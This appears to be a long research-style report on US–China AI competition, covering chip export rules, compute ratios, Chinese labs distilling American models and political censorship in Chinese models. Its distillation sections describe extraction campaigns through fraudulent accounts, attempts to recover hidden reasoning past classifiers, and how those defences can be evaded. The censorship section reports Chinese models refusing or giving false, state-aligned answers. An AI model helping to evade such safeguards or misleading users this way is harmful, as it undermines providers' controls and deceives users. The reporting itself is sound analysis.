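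The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a TechCrunch calculation that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than a year for a training run of 10^25 operations. A Chinese lab can still rent enough chips for modest experiments without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a competitive flagship model in a reasonable time.

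The rule treats linked data centres as one and covers access through intermediaries. The National Law Review explains in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts using them for this purpose. The law firm Katten notes in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that a customer from a third country is also covered if it trains models for a Chinese company. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

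Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, though recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if they file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

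How much the rule will restrict China depends on decisions officials have yet to make. They will judge licence applications case by case, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes, so they could approve many. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, which will help ByteDance and Alibaba keep renting chips for their main businesses. The rule came out as Trump left to meet Xi. He has often made technology threats before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), and could offer to relax the rule in a later deal.

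### Bought, rented and smuggled chips

Renting has been the largest source of American compute for Chinese companies, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data to rented servers there over the internet could have taken months.

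Chinese companies also buy chips that the export rules allow, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. Cards of this type are normally used for games and design, and they fall just below the export limits. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027, but it made that forecast before the November rule.

Enough chips are smuggled into China to affect any comparison between the two countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, though prosecutors haven't proved most of these allegations. Most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected.

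Enforcement seems to reduce chip smuggling. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government started requiring permits to export chips. 80,000 Hours reports that China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some of the trade may have moved elsewhere, so total smuggling probably fell by less.

### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

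Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. The table compares the two companies' output and leading chips, and includes Epoch AI's rough assumption about the price of Huawei's chip.

| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
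| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Leading chip | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit operations a second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Data read from memory per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes |
| Price | About $20,000 | About $40,000 |

Huawei's chips are weaker largely because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei can use larger chips or put several in one package, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, and Nvidia is enlarging its packages too.

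Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total use slower memory, and most of the rest use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or obtained illegally. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

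China's memory makers are expanding quickly. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73 times to 11 times, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from about three times to nine. Even if China's memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most about a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

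The raw figures understate how useful Huawei's chips are for some work. To write an answer, a model must repeatedly read its weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. Huawei's chip offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's. Chinese companies can therefore use Huawei's chips to serve customers and save their Nvidia chips for training.

Training is harder, partly because Huawei's software is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Other labs have had more success. Z.ai is the only notable lab whose published training documents record the use of Huawei's chips, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, and Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 on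 Chinese processors. So Chinese labs can train large models on domestic chips, but none has yet shown it can reach the frontier on them.

### Sixteen to one or nine to one

Two common estimates of the US lead over China in AI compute, 16 to one and nine to one, compare different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which takes the 16-to-one figure from IFP, describes it as a comparison between the top American labs and the Chinese labs, including compute that the Chinese labs rent abroad. 80,000 Hours uses the same figure for the two countries as a whole. The nine-to-one figure, from Parrack, compares the two countries and includes the many chips that no frontier lab uses.

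Both estimates can be right if the share of US compute that American labs control is about 1.8 times the share of China's compute that Chinese labs control. This assumes that both estimates count chips in the same way.

By Parrack's figure, a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which is hard to reconcile with 16 to one unless the counterpart is unusually well supplied. The ratio depends heavily on which Chinese lab is chosen. An older estimate by AI Futures Project put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%, a ratio of between five and ten to one.

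Other ratios follow from Epoch AI's data on who owns chips and where they are.

| What the ratio compares | US to China | Rented and smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top American labs and Chinese labs (IFP, cited by ChinaTalk) | 16 to 1 | Counts chips that Chinese labs rent abroad |
| The five largest American owners and all Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 14 to 1 | Leaves out both |
| The two countries (Parrack) | 9 to 1 | Depends on the method |
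| Chips that have ended up in each country since 2022 | 7 to 1 | Leaves out chips rented abroad |
| A leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 3.5 to 1 | Depends on the method |

The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts the five American companies' share of the world's compute at just over 70% and Chinese companies' share at just over 5%. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips would add about three percentage points to China's share, which would reduce the ratio to between eight and nine to one. The fourth row comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and includes chips made in China.

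Comparing the computing power of labs is the better way to judge who can train the stronger model, while comparing countries gives a better idea of how much AI each economy can use. Neither comparison shows how quickly the gap is changing. Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, so the American lead in owned compute will probably grow unless China imports many more chips.

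### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, and DeepSeek's change of chips

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026, but missed the date. Some reports blamed the chip rules. But one person told Reuters, in a report published by The Business Times, that American labs' defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and that the new rule could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

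The rule threatens Moonshot more directly because Moonshot prefers to rent compute from foreign providers. A person familiar with its operations said that Chinese data centres couldn't make up for the loss of that foreign capacity, and that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not arrive until mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too. Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

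DeepSeek has gone further towards domestic hardware despite its failure with R2. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is adopting Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software to run on them. That should protect DeepSeek from future American rules, but its engineers must spend time on problems that Nvidia solved years ago.

None of this yet shows how much the November rule will slow Chinese AI. Existing customers are still in the 90-day transition period, and the predictions of delays come from unnamed people, some of whom may want the rule to look damaging or ineffective. But foreign data centres already seem to be losing Chinese business. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that the region now has more computing capacity than it can rent out.

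### Whether the controls slowed China or made it more self-reliant

Supporters say the chip controls have kept China short of its most important resource for AI. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Anthropic wants them tightened, which would also hurt its Chinese competitors.

Critics argue that the controls have pushed China to build an industry that will eventually not need American chips. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, whose company would profit if the government relaxed the controls, has said that Nvidia lost its Chinese market because of them. According to Park's *The Great Decoupling*, Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market is projected to fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, while Huawei has about half the market. Chan told Congress that scarce compute had also made Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency.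 *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can make its lead permanent.

Market share is weaker evidence of self-reliance than it looks. Huawei can have half of the market because the market is much smaller than it would be if Chinese companies could buy chips freely. Beijing also helped Huawei by holding back the H200. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022.

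Export controls explain only part of the shortage. AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that they made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which were also spending about a quarter as much on chips as American companies. On those figures, lower spending contributed more to the gap than higher prices did. But Chinese companies may have spent less partly because the chips they wanted weren't for sale.

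For now, the evidence that the controls slow China is stronger. Chinese companies went to great trouble to rent and smuggle American chips, which they wouldn't have done if domestic chips were good enough. The critics could still be right about the 2030s. Chinese labs using Huawei's chips find faults in its software, and Epoch AI thinks that fixing them could improve both the chips and the models, much as American labs have helped Nvidia.

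The next two years should provide better evidence. If the controls are what limits Chinese labs, those that rent chips abroad, such as Moonshot, should slow down more than those with domestic chips, such as DeepSeek. Both also face the new defences against distillation, so a slowdown at both would be weak evidence about the effect of chip controls. The test of the efficiency argument is whether Chinese labs keep getting better models than American labs from the same amount of compute, because American labs can copy any method that a Chinese lab publishes.

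The best test of China's self-reliance in chips is how much high-bandwidth memory it makes. Epoch AI assumes in its forecast that CXMT, the largest Chinese producer, will devote 55,000 wafers a month to this memory by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If CXMT far exceeds those figures, and a Chinese lab trains a model close to the frontier entirely on domestic chips, export controls will have delayed China less than their supporters expect.

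## How much Chinese developers gain by learning from American models

Chinese developers make up for part of their chip shortage by learning from models that American labs paid to develop. According to the best-known estimate, this practice, called distillation, cuts the American lead from about 13 months to six and a half. Large-scale distillation almost certainly happens, but its effect is hard to measure. Reasonable changes to the assumptions can double the estimated effect or reduce it to almost nothing.

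### Why distillation is cheaper than reinforcement learning

To distil a model, a developer sends it thousands or millions of questions and tasks, saves the responses and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The student learns to predict each fragment of the teacher's response, much as it learned to predict ordinary text in pretraining. Responses that include the teacher's reasoning are the most valuable, because they show how to reach an answer.

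In reinforcement learning, a model has to find solutions by itself. If it solves a programming task once in 200 attempts, it must write about 200 long attempts to earn one reward, and the reward doesn't show which steps in the successful attempt mattered. If a stronger model solves the task half the time, a developer can get a complete solution from it in about two attempts and train on every line. This training, called distillation, also reduces the compute needed for later reinforcement learning. Once the developer's model can solve the task one time in four, it needs only about four attempts per reward.

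A small model can gain a lot by learning from a stronger one. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its most powerful model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to an article in the Hindustan Times. Because the stronger model was DeepSeek's own, the result doesn't measure what Chinese labs gain from Claude or GPT. The small model also had a lot of room to improve, which may have made the gain larger.

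Besides collecting worked solutions from stronger models, labs use them to invent new training tasks, remove errors from existing data and grade a student model's work during reinforcement learning, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Grading matters most when a simple program can't check the answer, as when a model has rewritten a large piece of software. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert describes most distillation as fairly harmless work of this kind, in which a lab uses many tokens to refine data it already has.

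Distillation is only a partial substitute for compute. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* points out that a teacher's answers don't always improve the student and can clash with what it has already learned. IFP adds that a student gains less if it is much smaller than its teacher. A lab therefore still needs plenty of chips to train a student large enough to benefit fully.

### Other ways of following

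A trailing lab also benefits from knowing that something can be done. Several other labs built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released the first one, o1. Epoch AI gives an older example from biology, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Neither case required access to the original model's weights. Researchers who know that an approach works can skip the alternatives that the leader tried first.

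American successes also influence what Chinese companies choose to work on. Before ChatGPT, DeepSeek was considering projects such as nuclear fusion and air taxis, according to a source quoted by the newsletter AI Under Heaven. ChatGPT's success persuaded Liang Wenfeng that language models were a good bet.

Chinese developers can also save money by waiting. American labs pay high prices for the newest specialised data and for reinforcement learning "environments", which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. As ChinaTalk notes, suppliers often sell the same products to more buyers at lower prices a few months later, so a developer that waits can get similar training for less. Ideas also spread through published papers, casual conversation and researchers who change jobs.

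Chinese labs also use American models as research assistants. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and study new model designs. Such use is hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial use, since engineers worldwide use Claude to write software.

A developer that stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once. IFP believes that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights, and that American companies can't currently stop them. But the main public allegations of 2026 are about models' outputs, not stolen weights.

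### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives that month, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

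On April 23, a White House memo alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns, mostly by Chinese entities. In June, Anthropic wrote to senators accusing Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses through 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much larger totals. The daily averages in the table are calculated from its figures.

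| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, although its total was smaller. Alibaba's total probably includes some of the exchanges in the June letter, because the dates overlap. Anthropic also accused MiniMax and SenseTime of collecting Claude's responses but gave no new volumes for them.

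The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation in a joint advisory that September, calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. The agencies alleged that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. They also challenged DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

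Anthropic is well placed to count exchanges because it can see its own traffic, but it competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. The agencies' findings aren't fully independent of Anthropic, since Caixin Global reports that Anthropic and OpenAI strongly promoted the investigation. The two accounts also differ in emphasis. Anthropic describes campaigns aimed at its Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, whereas the agencies make Fable central to their case against Moonshot.

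An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Most of Z.ai's exchanges were for cleaning data it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work, and that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. If so, some of the traffic served customers and may have added little to training.

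Still, the volumes are large enough to matter. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the stage of R1's training that imitates good solutions. If the three companies had equal shares of the February data, each would have about 8 to 21 times that amount, less than the "orders of magnitude" CNAS describes.

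At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or a tenth to a quarter of the text used to pretrain DeepSeek's V3. This probably overstates the amount of useful data, because long programming jobs repeat much of the same text in each request.

### Replies from China and from independent experts

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Several leading Chinese labs also deny that distillation explains their progress.

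Chinese officials took a softer line in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue at meetings in Chengdu in July. Their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They made no concrete commitments. On August 1, the Communist Party's theoretical magazine, Qiushi, rejected the accusation of theft and presented distillation as a way to keep AI development open to the whole world.

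Distillation is standard practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that many researchers describe it openly. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to train an Alibaba model. Chinese government policies encourage companies to use distillation to make small, cheap models for factories, but the documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

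Distillation has American defenders too. On July 24, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised collection of data. Nvidia sells chips to open-model developers, and Meta used distillation to train its open-weight Muse Glimmer model, so broad restrictions would hurt both companies. Michael Kratsios, who wrote the White House memo, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, according to LawAI.

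The dispute is mostly about permission and scale. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but the law is less clear than their terms of service. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, and that this is why American companies chose to lobby instead of sue. Critics point out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries, as Fortune (2026) reported. The settlement weakens Anthropic's moral complaint but doesn't affect whether its figures are right.

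Chinese labs have also made innovations that they couldn't have learned from American models' answers. One is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores about the text it has already processed, so that long texts need less memory. DeepSeek published the method, so American labs can use it too. But Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has said that Chinese breakthroughs have mainly optimised AI models and not developed the principles underneath them.

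The most important disagreement is about how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Outsiders can't easily measure how much Chinese developers gain by learning from American models. As CNAS explains, a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the data distilled from American models and once without it. Nobody outside the companies has the necessary data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

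Indirect evidence of how much Chinese labs gain from American models is weak. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but they could have picked this up from chatbot transcripts on the internet. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs have learned most from American models in programming, where they are also closest to the frontier. The largest known distillation campaigns did target programming, but in CAISI's April tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was further behind GPT-5.5 in programming than in mathematics. This result doesn't rule out a large benefit, especially from data collected after April, but it's not what one would expect if distillation had nearly closed the gap in programming.

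### How a 16-fold compute advantage becomes a 13-month lead

IFP has made the most detailed estimate of how much Chinese labs gain from distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the estimate starts from the top American labs having about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

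The calculation depends on how fast "effective compute" grows. Effective compute combines the amount of processing power with the efficiency of the methods that use it, so a lab that doubles both has four times as much. If R is the leader's compute advantage and G is the number of times effective compute multiplies each year, then

lead in months = 12 × ln R / ln G

If effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (G ≈ 13), a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's effective compute would take 13 months to reach the leader's present level. Fourfold growth in processing power and slightly more than threefold growth in efficiency would produce this rate. Gaining 6.5 months through distillation would then be equivalent to having four times as much compute, in effect reducing the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold.

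The result depends heavily on the two inputs. The table gives the lead in months for the 16-to-one ratio and for Parrack's two ratios, which are nine to one between the countries and 3.5 to one between a leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 16 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 19 | 15 | 8 |
| 13-fold | 13 | 10 | 6 |
| 30-fold | 10 | 8 | 4 |

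The measured lag between American and Chinese models is about seven months. With IFP's inputs, compute alone would produce a lag of 13 months, so distillation and everything else that helps Chinese labs would account for the difference of about six months. With a compute ratio of 3.5 to one and the same growth rate, compute alone would produce a lag of six months, leaving no reduction to attribute to distillation. The smaller ratio is arguably the right one, because the lag compares individual labs' models. But American labs also learn from one another, so their combined compute matters too.

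IFP used different figures in an August 2026 report. It put the American compute advantage at 10 to one and the current lead at eight months, and added that countering distillation could extend the lead by about seven months. The total of 15 months is close to the other estimate, but a 10-to-one advantage equals 15 months only if effective compute grows about sixfold a year, less than half the 13-fold rate. IFP attributes the seven-month figure to an estimate by American industry, which wants the government to act against distillation.

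DeepSeek's R1 experiments are also a questionable basis for estimating the gain. DeepSeek trained much smaller models on the output of R1, a strong Chinese model, and had access to all of R1's reasoning. A frontier-sized Chinese model trained on Claude's output has less room to improve, and its developer may get only part of Claude's reasoning. On the other hand, Chinese labs now have far more data than the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used, and they also use American models for grading and data cleaning.

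ChinaTalk estimates that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months in total from following, because cheaper data, borrowed ideas and theft also help. It also estimates that the true American lead is about two months longer than the measured one, because American labs keep their best models private for longer. But a longer lead implies a smaller gain from following, unless China's lag without following is also longer. If China is nine months behind and would be 13 behind without following, it gains only four months.

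According to the Hindustan Times, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Distillation probably saves several months for the Chinese labs that use it most, but the evidence doesn't justify a figure as precise as six and a half months.

### The new American defences

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation to defend their models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University. They did so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft for safety research.

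Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests, to block attempts to extract it. Anthropic also bans accounts, limits use and charges for some blocked requests, which makes failed attempts expensive. On October 12, it announced that these measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by 90–99% while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of requests, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI reported that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

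The defences also cost Anthropic money, perhaps 5–7% of its revenue, or roughly $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year at its July sales rate. Anthropic would be unlikely to accept that loss if it thought distillation was harmless, although it would also gain a lot from having a weaker Chinese competitor.

The 90–99% figure covers only the reasoning tokens that Anthropic knows distillers extracted, not any extraction it missed. Even a 99% cut could leave plenty of data. If it applied equally to all exchanges, Alibaba would still have about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. That might be enough to improve a small model a lot, but it would help a model near the frontier less.

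Models' final answers also remain visible, because customers are paying for them. This matters most in programming, where a developer can run the code to check that it works and train on the successful examples. Labs can also keep using the data they have already collected. If one Chinese developer improves an open-weight model through distillation, others can distil that model without using an American company's services. Anthropic itself expects distillers to find ways around the new safeguards.

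If distillation is worth about six months, effective defences against it should gradually lengthen the Chinese lag. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six. But the November chip rule could also lengthen the lag, so comparing Chinese developers with each other would be a better test of the defences. If the defences work, a company that doesn't distil American models should gain ground on Chinese rivals that do.

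### Why following may not be enough to overtake

ByteDance may provide that comparison, because in July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology publication LatePost, quoted in AI Under Heaven, Zhang reasoned that distillation mainly reproduces what Claude can already do. It could therefore help ByteDance keep narrowing the gap, but "it will be difficult to truly surpass" the frontier that way.

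Zhang acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. ByteDance can withstand this better than a start-up could, because it has other income. Zhang may have had political as well as technical reasons. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, which matters to a company with large businesses abroad. The decision was also a limited change, because ByteDance had prohibited distillation of closed models since 2023.

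Zhang's argument holds for distillation alone. A student that only imitates its teacher has no examples of work the teacher can't do, and by the time it has learned, the teacher's developer usually has a better model. The Hindustan Times compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who can't overtake the boat. Liang Wenfeng similarly warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower if it kept imitating instead of doing original work.

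But Chinese labs can distill several American models with different strengths, then improve the result with their own reinforcement learning. Kimi K3's first place on a test of business automation shows that a follower can lead in a particular kind of work. Distillation also saves compute that a lab can spend on original research. Chinese companies learned from foreign competitors before they led the world in solar panels, and followers in AI could also take the lead if they built up enough research and hardware of their own.

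If American labs slowed down, they would lose their main advantage over followers, that of regularly making new discoveries for others to copy. How much this would matter depends on whether Chinese developers have the compute to continue by themselves.

Automated AI research could either hurt or help Chinese developers that learn from American models. Researchers at Chinese labs told the Hindustan Times that models able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers won't have. In that case, companies that had relied on copying would fall further behind. But AI Under Heaven points out that if a Chinese lab managed to distil the ability to build successors, it would never need to copy an American model again.

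## Whether authoritarian government gives AI worse values

People who fear a Chinese lead in AI often say that a model built under an authoritarian government would have worse values. Some mean that Chinese models repeat the state's political views, which controlled tests largely support. Others mean that Chinese models would behave worse in general, but Chinese and American models give very similar answers to questions about everyday morality. A separate worry is that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to make its rule permanent. Tests of models can't settle this, because it is a prediction about what a government would do.

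### How political rules reach a model

China's rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or help people mobilise. Before launch, their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

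By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed this process. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that run on a model already on file, according to a public notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how providers should comply. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company among the organisations that drafted the standard. It covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination, obscenity and invasion of privacy as well as threats to the state. The table lists the standard's main requirements and shows whether their effects remain after someone downloads a model's weights.

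| Stage | What the standard asks for | Does the effect remain in downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data | Reject a source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy" | Yes |
| Filtering data | Remove such content using keywords, classifiers and human checks | Yes |
| Later training | Train the model further on examples that people have labelled for safety | Yes, unless someone alters the model |
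| Testing | Give acceptable answers to at least 90% of sampled questions | Yes, if the developer retrained the model to pass |
| Running the service | Screen users' requests and suspend people who repeatedly break the rules | No |

The suggested tests include at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and it must refuse 95% of them. They also include at least 500 questions on subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China, and has a reason to train it to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects. Users are less likely to notice this than a refusal. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a shift from refusals toward answers of this kind in Chinese models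 that handle images as well as text.

Companies censor their own models, and officials check their work. When Chinese police inspected AI services in 2026, they found that most operators had concentrated on reducing inappropriate answers and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and data, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. Most of the companies also had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data. The rules on answers therefore probably shape Chinese models more than the rules on data do. A regulator can test a model's answers in an afternoon but can't easily inspect all of its training data.

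### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question in about 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Z.ai's ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8% of the time.

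Some Chinese models also gave more false answers than the American models did. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8% for Baichuan and ChatGLM and 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Not every false answer is censorship, because models also invent facts about subjects they know little about.

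Chinese-language training data could in principle explain the refusals, since decades of censorship have removed a lot of political writing from the Chinese internet. If that were the main cause, a Chinese model should refuse far less often in English. Pan and Xu found that language made some difference, but much less than the model's country of origin. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which makes general caution or poor ability an unlikely explanation.

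Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the regulations caused the refusals. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and the version tested came out before the 2023 rules took effect, which fits a regulatory explanation. But ChatGLM also originated at a university, and its developers may have had different priorities. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models.

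*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, separates political censorship from general caution more cleanly. It gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the setting, using China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. A merely cautious model should refuse about equally often in all three, but the Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China.

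The experiment also varied whether a request criticised the government and whether it would help people organise. Organising had the larger effect on refusals, and Chinese models often refused to help with peaceful gatherings even when the purpose was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found the same priority among human censors, who left a lot of criticism online but removed posts that could lead people to gather. The models are less selective than those censors, because they also refuse some requests for criticism unrelated to organising.

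### What remains when people run the weights abroad

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek's R1, found that the company's API sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The filter that produces this message is part of DeepSeek's service, so people who run R1's weights on their own computers avoid it. Pan and Xu also tested models through APIs, so filters may have caused some of the refusals they counted.

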